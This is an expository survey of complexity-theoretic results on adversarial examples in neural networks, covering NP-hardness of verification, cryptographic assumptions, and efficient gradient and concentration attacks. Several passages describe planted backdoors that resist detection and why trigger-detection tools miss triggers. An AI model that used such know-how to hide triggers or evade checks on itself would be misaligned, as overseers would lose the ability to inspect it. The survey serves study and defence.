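# When Adversarial Examples Exist but Cannot Be Found in Polynomial Time: The Cryptographic Hardness Results

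## What it means for an adversarial example to exist and to be findable

An adversarial example is an input built to make a trained machine learning model produce a wrong output. Most of these models are neural networks, functions that turn an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. Training sets the weights. A classifier is a network whose output is a label, such as the digit in a picture of handwriting. Researchers have known since about 2013 that tiny changes to an image can change the label a network assigns to it, and they have been developing new defenses and new attacks ever since.

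Most of that contest concerns attacks that work. A smaller body of theory, on the border between machine learning and cryptography, studies cases where harmful inputs exist, possibly in enormous numbers, but no algorithm can find one in a reasonable time, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Such a claim needs exact definitions of "harmful", "exist", "find" and "reasonable time" before it can be true or false.

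### Small-change examples and collisions

Take a scan of a handwritten 3 that a network classifies correctly. Shift the shades of its pixels by amounts too slight for a reader to notice, and the network may output 8. This is a small-change adversarial example: an input close to a correctly handled one that makes the output change sharply. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the standard definition, under the name "sensitivity adversarial example". For a classifier $f$ and a correctly classified input $x$, it is an input $x^*$ with

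$$f(x^*) \neq f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The double bars denote a measure of the size of a change, such as the number of altered pixels or the largest shift in any single pixel, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. This bound stands in for the requirement that the picture still show the same thing.

A collision is the opposite failure, in which the network maps two different inputs to unusually close outputs. The output here is best thought of as an embedding, a list of numbers that later software uses to compare images. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) consider a network $M$ that takes lists of integers as inputs, and call two distinct inputs $x, x'$ $\delta$-colliding if $\|M(x') - M(x)\| \le \delta$. A smaller $\delta$ makes a stronger example. They illustrate this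 with pictures of ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing. They trained a network so that the embeddings of one boot and a doctored version of it are much closer together than the embeddings of that boot and another picked at random.

The usual name for this second failure, "invariance-based adversarial example", covers two different things. Tramèr and colleagues require that the true label change while the network's label stays the same. In their example, changing only 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into what people read as a 5, but the network still outputs 3. Bogdanov and colleagues require only that the inputs differ, so a person may well give both the same label. Their version is more practical for proving theorems because a computer can check it, whereas checking the other takes a panel of human readers.

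Robustness to small-change examples and robustness to collisions are separate properties, so a theorem about one has no direct consequence for the other. For instance, a function that returns zero for every input has no small-change examples, because its output never changes, but every pair of inputs is a perfect collision. A function that multiplies every pixel value by a million has no close collisions among integer inputs, because any two different inputs give outputs at least a million apart, but even a small change in the input changes the output enormously.

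In real networks, preventing one failure can cause the other. Tramèr and colleagues examined a handwritten-digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87 percent of test images, changing each pixel by up to 0.4 (on a scale from 0 to 1) could not alter its correct answer. They then made changes within that limit that altered the digit a person would read. The classifier's answers matched human labels on 60 percent of the images from their automated attack and 12 percent of those they altered by hand. The guarantee was sound, but it held the classifier's answer fixed over a region in which the correct answer changed.

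### Existence and search

The claim that a network "has" adversarial examples might mean that such inputs exist, that an attacker with unlimited computing time would find one, or that an attacker with a realistic amount of time would.

One can prove that adversarial examples exist without producing any. A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, so with 256 shades of gray per pixel there are $256^{784}$ possible images, a number with almost 1,900 digits. If a network outputs ten numbers between 0 and 1, each rounded to three decimals, there are only about $10^{30}$ possible outputs. Vast numbers of images must therefore share an output, although this argument does not identify any two of them. Matches this coarse are also easy to find, since changing the shade of one corner pixel often leaves the rounded output the same. That is why the definition of a collision needs the word "unusually", and why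 it matters so much how small $\delta$ is. For small-change examples, *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) cites a series of similar existence results. If a classifier makes any errors on certain idealized distributions, such as the bell curve in many dimensions, the geometry of the distribution guarantees that almost every input lies near a misclassified one. It is unclear whether the same holds for photographs or speech, because nobody has a precise description of those distributions.

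An unbounded attacker, one with no limit on computing time, can find any adversarial example that exists by testing every candidate, provided the inputs come from a finite list and a computer can run the test. For the 784-pixel image, if each pixel can stay as it is or move one shade up or down, there are $3^{784}$ variants, or roughly $10^{374}$. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about $10^{356}$ seconds, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. An unbounded attacker could still complete the search. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that their result needs a limit on the attacker because exhaustive search would otherwise find any secret that a network's creator had hidden in it.

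The important gap is between what an unbounded attacker can find and what an efficient one can. A large number of candidate inputs does not create this gap by itself. The number of routes across a country is also astronomical, but a navigation program finds the shortest one quickly because the problem's structure lets it skip nearly all the others. Networks also have structure that an attacker can use. An attacker who has the weights can compute the direction in which the output changes fastest and push the input that way, as many practical attacks do. Garg and colleagues also cite a 2019 theorem by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, which shows that an efficient attacker can find adversarial examples by changing only a vanishing fraction of an input's features, if those features are statistically independent and distance is measured by the number of features changed.

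A search through a long list of candidates may be hard, but the hardness has to be proved for each problem. Cryptographers have worked for decades with the distinction between a solution that exists and one that can be found. Suppose a message of a million bits is encrypted with a 128-bit key. There are $2^{128}$ possible keys, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. An unbounded attacker can try them all, and if the message is ordinary prose, every key but the right one will almost certainly yield gibberish. No cipher design can prevent this when the key is so much shorter than the message, but the scheme can still be secure against an attacker who cannot try every key. Garg and colleagues proposed applying this idea to classifiers, using a formal game between a challenger and an attacker. They observed that work on certified robustness, the kind of guarantee described above, had treated the attacker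 as unbounded and so had tried to rule out the existence of small-change examples. If real attackers have limited computing power, a defender may not need such a strong guarantee.

### Efficient attackers and hard problems

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input size $n$. For $n = 784$, $n^3$ is about 482 million, a number of steps that a computer can handle easily. An efficient attacker is any polynomial-time algorithm, and it may make random choices. The definition doesn't restrict how the algorithm was found. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) argues that security definitions of this type therefore already cover efficient attackers built with AI. The open question is whether the underlying problems stay hard as people and AI get better at finding attacks.

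Polynomial time describes how running time grows with input size, and it can mislead about any fixed size. The function $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ eventually outgrows every polynomial, but at $n = 784$ it equals $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, which is less than $n^3$. At $n = 10^6$ it has more than 300 digits, while $n^3$ has 19.

Recent work on 3-SAT also shows that a result about growing inputs may not matter at practical sizes. The problem asks for a way of setting $n$ variables to true or false that meets a list of conditions, called clauses, each involving three variables. Many computer scientists had supposed that every algorithm for it needs time exponential in $n$, a conjecture known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the conjecture with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$, though its running time is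 still far from polynomial. OpenAI announced its own refutation the same month, but Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* showed that its algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. Similarly, a proof that finding adversarial examples becomes infeasible as networks grow does not by itself establish how safe a particular network with 784 inputs is.

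3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a full one takes seconds. Whether P equals NP was still an open question when they wrote on November 28, 2026, and most computer scientists believe the two are not equal.

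Checking a proposed adversarial example of either kind requires running the network on two inputs and measuring two distances. If P equaled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could therefore find any such example that exists. Proving unconditionally that some examples this easy to check exist but can't be found in polynomial time would thus also prove that P differs from NP. Since nobody has proved that, every such result has to begin with an assumption.

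An attacker may also succeed by chance, so the theorems limit the probability of success. A probability is negligible if it falls faster than one over any polynomial in the input size; in symbols, $f(n) \cdot n^c$ tends to zero for every positive $c$. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible, but $1/n^3$ is not. This definition is useful because polynomially many attempts, each with a negligible chance of success, still have only a negligible chance overall. By contrast, an attacker whose independent attempts each succeed with probability $1/n^3$, and who can check the results, needs only about $n^3$ attempts to succeed more often than not, which is still polynomial time.

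A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some instances. It is hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails, except with small probability, on instances drawn at random from a stated distribution. Even if finding adversarial examples is hard in the worst case, an efficient attack could still break every network anyone has ever trained, because the hard instances may be artificial networks built only for a proof. Cryptography needs at least average-case hardness, because users pick their keys at random and each user needs their own key to be secure.

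Machine learning often mixes worst-case and average-case requirements. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes the standard model of learning as one where the learner must handle the worst possible target function but only has to be accurate on random examples. A theorem about attacks may likewise allow an arbitrary network and a random input, or a random network and an arbitrary input, so it helps to check what is random in each result.

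Results also differ in what the attacker can access. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, while a white-box attacker has all the weights. Anyone with the weights can run the network, so white-box access includes everything black-box access offers. A hardness proof is therefore stronger if it holds against white-box attackers, and an attack is stronger if it needs only black-box access. The formal game of Garg and colleagues lets the attacker query the classifier, while Bogdanov and colleagues give the attacker the complete description of the network.

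### Proof by reduction

No one can examine every possible attack, including those not yet invented, so cryptographers use reductions. To show that a task is hard, they show that anyone who could do it could also solve another problem that researchers have long tried and failed to solve.

To apply this argument to adversarial examples, let $H$ be a problem that researchers believe is hard, and suppose that an efficient attacker $A$ finds adversarial examples for some family of networks. We can then use $A$ to build an algorithm $B$ for $H$. $B$ translates an instance of $H$ into a network from the family, runs $A$ on it, and translates the resulting adversarial example back into a solution of the instance. If both translations take polynomial time, $B$ solves $H$ in polynomial time, so if $H$ is hard, no such $A$ exists. The first translation usually needs the most care. If $A$ succeeds only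 on random networks, the networks that $B$ builds must look random too, or $A$ may fail on them. This is one reason why results about random networks require problems that are hard on average.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple example from learning theory. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Suppose an efficient algorithm could learn the decryption function from examples. An eavesdropper could then make up as many messages as needed, encrypt them, and train a model on the ciphertexts, each labeled with its original message. The trained model could then decrypt other people's messages. So if the encryption is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn any class of functions that includes the decryption function, no matter how many examples it has time to process.

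The reduction turns an attack on the network into a solution of $H$, but not the reverse. If someone solved $H$, the theorem would lose its support, but the adversarial examples might still be hard to find.

### One-way functions, signatures and lattices

The weakest assumption commonly used as $H$ is that one-way functions exist. A one-way function $f$ is easy to compute, but given $f(x)$ for a random $x$, an efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding any input that $f$ maps to the same value. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate, as recovering the primes from their product seems to be much harder. No function has been proved one-way, and such a proof would also show that P differs from NP. The converse is not known, because even if P differs from NP, the hard instances could be too rare or too difficult to generate for one-way functions to exist.

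One-way functions are enough to build digital signatures. A digital signature is a tag on a message that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a private signing key can make. In the form of the guarantee that Garg and colleagues use, an efficient attacker who has the public key and has seen signatures on other messages still cannot sign a new message. An unbounded attacker can, by trying every possible tag until one passes the public check. Valid signatures therefore exist for many messages that the key holder never signed, but an efficient attacker cannot find them. The signing key is an example of a secret, meaning here information that makes an otherwise infeasible search easy for whoever holds it.

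Other results rely on lattice problems. A lattice is the set of all points that one can reach by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some given vectors, which together form a basis. In the plane, take the basis vectors (14, 7) and (9, 4). Twice the first minus three times the second is (1, 2), and no nonzero vector in this lattice is shorter. Such a vector is easy to find by hand in two dimensions, but in many hundreds of dimensions, a basis of long vectors can make the short ones very hard to find. The approximate shortest vector problem asks for a nonzero lattice vector that is within a given factor of the shortest, and it gets easier as the factor grows. Cryptography relies on the problem being hard for factors that grow only polynomially with the dimension, for which no efficient algorithm is publicly known.

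Learning with errors, or LWE, is a problem about linear equations with small mistakes in them. Someone picks secret whole numbers $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and publishes many equations in them, with random coefficients, where all arithmetic wraps around at some number $q$ as hours do on a clock. Each published right-hand side is off by a small random amount. With $q = 97$ and the secret (12, 40), two such equations might be

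$$5s_1 + 20s_2 \approx 85, \qquad 33s_1 + 7s_2 \approx 93,$$

each of which misses the true value by one. Without the errors, the elimination method taught in school would recover the secret quickly. With them, every step of elimination multiplies and adds up the errors until they drown the answer. The decision version of LWE only asks whether a list of equations came from a secret in this way or has right-hand sides that are purely random.

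The decision version is well suited to short reductions. For example, *0/1 integer programming over polytopes of Chvátal rank one* (2026) converts the equations into a logical formula that, with high probability, is satisfiable exactly when the equations were generated from a secret. A single call to a program that decides whether such formulas are satisfiable would therefore solve the LWE problem.

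LWE matters because a theorem by Oded Regev connects its average-case hardness to the worst-case hardness of lattice problems. An efficient algorithm for random instances of LWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating short vectors in every lattice. Most average-case assumptions have no such backing. Bogdanov and colleagues trace the hardness of finding collisions in their networks to the same worst-case lattice problems. As far as anyone has announced, the LWE assumption has also survived recent scrutiny. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a new quantum attack applies to certain lattices with extra algebraic structure, but Anthropic found no improved attack on mainstream systems that use lattices without that structure.

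## Arbitrary networks and random networks: hard in the worst case, often easy in practice

The most general version of the search problem is to decide, for any network, whether some input in a given region produces a forbidden kind of output. No polynomial-time algorithm can do this correctly for every network unless P equals NP. Yet attackers routinely find adversarial examples for real networks, and researchers have proved that an efficient search almost always succeeds for some large families of inputs and networks.

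### A network that counts satisfied clauses

Most of these theorems concern ReLU networks. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ to the result. Deciding whether such a network has an input that violates a specification is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is in NP and every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, credits this result to Katz and colleagues and to Sälzer and Lange.

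Membership in NP requires a short certificate for every "yes" answer. A list of the units that output a positive value works better than the violating input itself, whose coordinates are real numbers and may have infinitely many digits. Given that list, the network reduces to a linear function. Linear programming, a polynomial-time method for solving systems of linear inequalities, then either finds a violating input that fits the list or shows that there is none.

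For the other half of the proof, Wurm sets out a network that counts how many clauses of a 3-SAT formula an input satisfies. Take a formula with three variables and two clauses,

$$\varphi = (a \lor b \lor c) \land (a \lor b \lor \neg c),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". The network has one input per variable, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. An attacker may also enter numbers such as 0.4, so the construction has to ensure that there is nothing to gain from them. For the variable $a$, with input $z_a$, the first hidden layer computes

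$$\alpha_a = 2\,\text{ReLU}(z_a - \tfrac12) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(z_a - 1), \qquad \alpha_{\neg a} = 2\,\text{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - z_a) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(-z_a).$$

The value $\alpha_a$ is 0 up to $z_a = \tfrac12$, rises to 1 at $z_a = 1$ and stays there. $\alpha_{\neg a}$ does the same in the opposite direction, reaching 1 at $z_a = 0$. At most one of them is positive for any input. The second hidden layer adds the three values for each clause $C$ to get $s_C$, then caps this sum at 1 by computing $\text{ReLU}(s_C) - \text{ReLU}(s_C - 1)$. The output $M$ is the sum of these capped values over all clauses. For $\varphi$ this takes 17 units: four for each variable, two for each clause and one for the output.

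| Input $(z_a, z_b, z_c)$ | Value of $a \lor b \lor c$ | Value of $a \lor b \lor \neg c$ | Output $M$ | Clauses satisfied after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2 |
| (0.3, 0.4, 0.9) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On inputs made of zeros and ones, $M$ is exactly the number of satisfied clauses. On any other input, $M$ is at most the number of clauses that the rounded input satisfies (with 0.5 rounding down). This is because a clause that the rounded input makes false has all three of its values equal to 0 and adds nothing to the output, while every other clause adds at most 1. For a formula with $m$ clauses, some real input therefore gives $M$ a value above $m - \tfrac12$ exactly when the formula is satisfiable. This is easy to settle for the two-clause formula, since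 $a = 1$ satisfies both clauses. With hundreds of variables and thousands of clauses, it can be as hard as any 3-SAT problem of that size, and if a verifier could always answer in polynomial time, P would equal NP.

The same network also works for small-change adversarial examples. Let a classifier output "alarm" when $M$ exceeds $m - \tfrac12$ and "safe" otherwise, and start from the input whose coordinates are all 0.5, where $M$ is 0. Changes of at most 0.5 per coordinate reach every combination of zeros and ones, so an adversarial example within that distance exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Larger weights in the first layer reduce the necessary distance from 0.5 by any desired factor.

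Certifying robustness means proving that this search has no solution. One adversarial example refutes a claim of robustness, and anyone can check it quickly, but a proof of robustness has to cover every input in the region. Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class co-NP, and Wurm places robustness certification there. By the clause-counting construction, certification is also as hard as any problem in that class. Unless NP equals co-NP, some robust networks have no short proof of their robustness.

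Wurm also classifies the problem of deciding whether all inputs whose outputs fall in a given region lie within a distance $\delta$ of one another. This is close to asking whether collisions exist, since a counterexample is a pair of distant inputs with outputs in the same region. This problem is co-NP-complete too, but the proof relies on instances in which no input maps into the region. It is still open whether the problem stays hard when some input is known to do so.

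Looking for a backdoor trigger is harder still. A trigger is a fixed patch of pixel values that forces the network to output a chosen class whatever the rest of the image shows. In the example, let the chosen class mean that $M$ is below 1.5, and suppose the patch covers $a$ and $b$. Setting both to 0 is a trigger, because the two clauses then require $c$ and $\neg c$, and no value of $c$ brings $M$ above 1. Asking whether there is a patch that works for all inputs involves one more alternation of quantifiers than asking about robustness. Wurm proves that for patches with values from a finite list, the trigger problem is complete for the next level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with P, NP and co-NP. A program that detects triggers by making polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier must therefore miss some triggers or raise false alarms, unless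 the hierarchy collapses to a lower level.

The finite list matters for the proof because if the patch could contain any real numbers, an attacker could set a variable to 0.5 and make both it and its negation count as false, which no true-or-false assignment allows. Wurm suggests this may be why detection programs that search over continuous patch values sometimes report triggers that nobody planted.

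*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that a little noise in the weights does not make these hard networks easy for exact verifiers, which are programs that always reach an answer and are never wrong. In the paper's setup, an opponent picks a network with weights between −1 and 1. Every weight and bias then shifts by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005. If an exact verifier ran in polynomial time on average over this noise, whatever network the opponent picked, efficient randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP, which few complexity theorists expect.

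The clause-counting network above is too fragile for such a proof, because its highest output for an unsatisfiable formula may be only 1 below that for a satisfiable one, and small shifts in thousands of weights can add up to more than 1. Soltanalian starts from Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than nine tenths of the clauses. A variant of the network with four ReLUs per clause has a highest output of $m/3$ in the satisfiable case and at most $3m/10$ in the other. A threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of $m/60$, or about $0.017m$, on each side. The noise moves the output by at most about $0.009m$ on average, and the probability that it changes the right answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$.

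In Soltanalian's simulations, the growing gap kept the proof's guarantee from becoming much more sensitive to noise as the network grew. When the number of unsatisfiable parts in the formula grew with the network, the noise level at which the guarantee held half the time stayed close to 0.0011 over a 128-fold increase in network size. With only one such part, that noise level fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085.

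### Why NP-hardness protects no particular network

None of this gives a defender any security. The theorems are worst-case results, and their hard networks encode logical formulas, unlike the networks people use to read handwriting or filter spam. Soltanalian's result is also limited to the worst case because, although the noise is random, an opponent chooses the network that receives it. Soltanalian makes no prediction about networks trained on data.

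The theorems also concern a harder task than the one real attackers face. An exact verifier has to be right in every case, including those where no adversarial example exists. An attacker only needs to find one example for one network and can give up on difficult cases.

A defender also cannot simply deploy one of the hard networks, because NP-hardness does not provide a way to generate hard formulas. For instance, a random formula with few clauses for its number of variables is almost always satisfiable, and simple methods find a solution. Even if the defender could generate hard formulas, they would still need a network that does something useful.

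If P differs from NP, the theorems rule out a polynomial worst-case running time, but they are consistent with one only slightly above polynomial. An annual competition compares programs that verify ReLU networks exactly, and Soltanalian notes that the difficulty varies substantially between benchmarks.

### Inputs with independent coordinates

Some theorems go further and show that an attacker can efficiently find adversarial examples for every classifier, as long as the inputs follow a simple distribution. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved the result mentioned earlier about inputs with statistically independent features. An input is a list of $n$ independently drawn coordinates, such as $n$ coin flips. The classifier errs on a set $S$ of inputs with total probability $\mu$. The distance between two inputs is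 the number of coordinates in which they differ (the Hamming distance), and the attacker can change a coordinate by any amount. Given a random input, the attacker wants to find a nearby input in $S$.

Such an input almost always exists because of concentration of measure. In 10,000 fair coin flips, the number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000. Let $S$ be the set of sequences with at most 5,000 heads, which is about half of all sequences. A typical sequence outside $S$ has around 5,050 heads, so turning 50 of them into tails is enough to reach $S$. Similarly, for any set with constant probability, almost every input is within a constant multiple of $\sqrt{n}$ changes of the set.

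Finding the right changes is harder if the attacker doesn't know the shape of $S$ and can only test whether particular inputs belong to it. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) uses the coin example to show that sampling random points nearby does not work. Flipping 50 randomly chosen coins in a sequence with 5,050 heads raises or lowers the number of heads by about seven. The chance that all 50 chosen coins were heads is about $10^{-15}$.

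In Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's more careful attack, the attacker goes through the coordinates in order and tracks the probability of ending up in $S$ if the remaining coordinates take fresh random values. Sampling many random completions gives a good estimate of this probability. If some value of the current coordinate would raise it by at least $\tau$, a threshold somewhat below $1/\sqrt{n}$, the attacker uses that value. If not, but the coordinate's actual value would lower the probability by $\tau$ or more, the attacker substitutes a value that doesn't lower it. Otherwise, the attacker leaves the coordinate unchanged.

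The probability starts at $\mu$ and cannot exceed 1, so it can rise by $\tau$ only about $1/\tau$ times, which limits the number of changes. Each untouched coordinate moves the probability by less than $\tau$, and on average these moves do not lower it. They mostly cancel, so $n$ of them typically add up to about $\tau\sqrt{n}$ rather than $\tau n$. If $\tau$ is small enough, they almost never bring the probability down from $\mu$ to 0. Once every coordinate has its final value, the probability must be 0 or 1, so it is nearly always 1.

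To raise the classifier's error rate from $\mu$ to $\rho$, the attacker changes on average at most

$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n \ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

coordinates. Take a classifier that errs on 10 percent of inputs and an attacker who wants it to err on 99 percent. With a million coordinates, the bound is about 46,000 changes, which is less than 5 percent of the input. With 784 coordinates it is about 1,290, which is more than there are, so the theorem guarantees nothing for an input the size of a small handwritten digit. The bound also gets worse quickly as the classifier gets better, because of the factor $1/\mu$. Once $\mu$ falls to around $1/\sqrt{n}$, the attacker may have to change everything.

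Etesami and colleagues removed this weakness by measuring changes in the probability as ratios. Their attacker acts when some value would multiply the probability by at least $e^{\lambda}$, or when the actual value would divide it by at least that much. This matters most when the probability is small. If it is 0.001, a single coordinate can reduce it to zero, and an attacker that reacts only to drops of at least 0.01 would not prevent it. The new attacker always prevents a drop to zero, because the ratio is infinite.

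One can count the changes by following the logarithm of the probability, which has to climb from $\ln \varepsilon$ to 0 if $S$ has probability $\varepsilon$. Each change gains at least $\lambda$ compared with leaving the coordinate alone, and the random values cost at most $\lambda^2/2$ per coordinate on average. If $T$ is the average number of changes, then

$$\lambda T - \frac{n\lambda^2}{2} \le \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}, \qquad\text{and the best choice of } \lambda \text{ gives}\qquad T \le \sqrt{2n\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}.$$

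For an error rate of 10 percent, this is about 2,100 changes out of a million coordinates, or 60 out of 784. These figures assume the attacker knows every probability exactly. A real attacker has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, which is too slow when they are tiny, so the practical attack stops in those rare cases. It succeeds with probability $1-\delta$, runs in time polynomial in $n/(\varepsilon\delta)$, and changes at most a constant times $\sqrt{n\ln(1/(\varepsilon\delta))}$ coordinates. For independent coordinates and Hamming distance, this matches the distance at which such inputs are sure to exist, up to the constant.

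Both attacks are black-box and work for any classifier, however it was trained. They need a way to test whether an input is misclassified, which for pictures may require a person to look at each one. Etesami and colleagues also proved that attackers need exponentially many queries if they fix them all in advance or only test inputs near the original.

The main limitation is the assumption that the parts of an input are independent. Neighboring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colors, and words in a sentence depend on one another. Etesami and colleagues extend their theorem to sequences in which later parts depend on earlier ones, but there each change also affects the parts that follow. The extension therefore limits how often the attacker intervenes, and the finished sequence may still be far from the one that would have appeared without an attack. The result also depends on how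 distance is measured. Etesami and colleagues cover the bell curve in many dimensions when the distance is the sum of all the shifts, but Garg and colleagues point out that the original theorem did not apply when the attacker must keep every shift small.

### Random networks and a single gradient step

Other results allow any input but assume the network's weights are random. Networks usually have random weights before training, so they are natural to study, though they do not yet perform any task. Since there are no correct labels, an attack counts as successful if a small change to the input flips the sign of the output.

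Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, considered ReLU networks with independent Gaussian weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that for any fixed nonzero input $x$ with $d$ coordinates, almost every such network has an adversarial example at a distance of roughly $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\|x\|$ is the Euclidean length of $x$. An attacker can find it by taking many small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest. The proof shows that few active units switch off along the way and that the remaining weights keep the gradient from fading. As a result, the output, which starts close to zero, moves toward zero at a steady rate or faster.

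In fact one step is usually enough. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved this for the function

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} a_\ell\,\text{ReLU}(w_\ell \cdot x).$$

The network has $k$ hidden units. Each $w_\ell$ has $d$ independent Gaussian weights with variance $1/d$, so its length is close to 1, and each $a_\ell$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. We scale the input to length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical coordinate has size about 1.

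The output $f(x)$ is typically about 0.7 in size, whatever $d$ and $k$ are. Each $w_\ell \cdot x$ follows a standard normal distribution and is positive half the time, so the square of its ReLU averages $\tfrac12$. When we square the sum, the random signs $a_\ell$ make the cross terms average to zero, which leaves $\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2] = \tfrac12$.

*The size of the gradient.* Only active units contribute to it:

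$$\nabla f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{\ell\,:\,w_\ell\cdot x>0} a_\ell w_\ell.$$

About half the units are active and each $w_\ell$ has length close to 1, so the same cancellation gives $\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 = \tfrac12$, and the gradient's length is also about 0.7.

*The step.* If $f$ were exactly linear near $x$, moving by $\eta$ would change the output by $\nabla f(x)\cdot\eta$. Choose

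$$\eta = -\frac{2f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\,\nabla f(x), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad f(x+\eta) \approx f(x) - 2f(x) = -f(x).$$

The step flips the sign of $f(x)$ and has length $2|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, or about 2. The input has length $\sqrt{d}$, which is 28 when $d = 784$, so the step is about 7 percent of the input's length. For a 224-by-224 color image, which has about 150,000 coordinates, it is about half a percent.

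This happens because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given input, so nearly all of the input's length has no effect on the output. A step of length 1 along the gradient has as much effect as the whole input.

The calculation depends on $f$ being nearly linear over a distance of 2, even though each ReLU has a kink. For a step of length 2 in a direction chosen independently of the weights, only about 2 percent of the hidden units switch on or off when $d = 784$, and the share shrinks as $d$ grows. But the gradient depends on the weights, so Bubeck and colleagues had to bound the change for all directions at once. Their proof for ReLU requires $k$ to be somewhat larger than $d$ but far below exponential in $d$, and the case of exponential width remains open.

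The attack needs very little information. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient directly, and one who sees only the numerical output can estimate it with $d+1$ queries by slightly changing one coordinate at a time. Bubeck and colleagues also show that for ReLU the attacker can replace the gradient with the sum of all the $a_\ell w_\ell$, which doesn't depend on the input, so the same direction works for almost any input.

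Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, with widths that can vary greatly from layer to layer. One gradient step still flips the sign with high probability, and its length is at most a constant times $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. The constant grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the guarantee is weaker for deep networks than for shallow ones. If the number of layers grows as a power of $d$, the network may compute a function so close to constant that no small change flips its sign. This is hardly a defense, since such a network gives almost the same output for very different inputs. For two-layer networks, *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the one-step result from ReLU to a broad range of activation functions, with a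 relative change that tends to zero as the network and the input dimension grow.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, with images scaled to length 28. For most of the 1,000 images they tried, gradient descent found an adversarial example only a few units away, about the distance the theory gives for random weights. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, 2023) gives a partial explanation for data that occupy only some of the available dimensions. Training changes each first-layer weight vector by adding multiples of the training inputs, so the part of the vector perpendicular to all of those inputs keeps its random starting values. The output therefore stays sensitive to small input changes in those directions.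 Starting from smaller weights, or penalizing large ones during training, makes the network more robust to such changes.

These attacks do not contradict Soltanalian's theorem. Noise of 0.0005 leaves the opponent's formula intact inside the network, whereas a fully random network contains no formula. The tasks also differ, because a gradient step finds some adversarial example at a modest distance but does not find the nearest one or prove that none is closer, as an exact verifier must.

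### Hardness on average

A defender benefits from the attacker's limited computing time only if finding adversarial examples is hard for the networks the defender actually produces. Garg and colleagues proved that this requires problems that are hard on average. Suppose a classifier's inputs can be sampled efficiently, and unbounded attackers fool it noticeably more often than efficient attackers do. Then one can efficiently generate logical formulas that are almost certainly satisfiable, but for which every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding a satisfying assignment. The two problems are connected because a formula can express that some input within the allowed distance gets the wrong label, and any satisfying assignment then describes an adversarial example.

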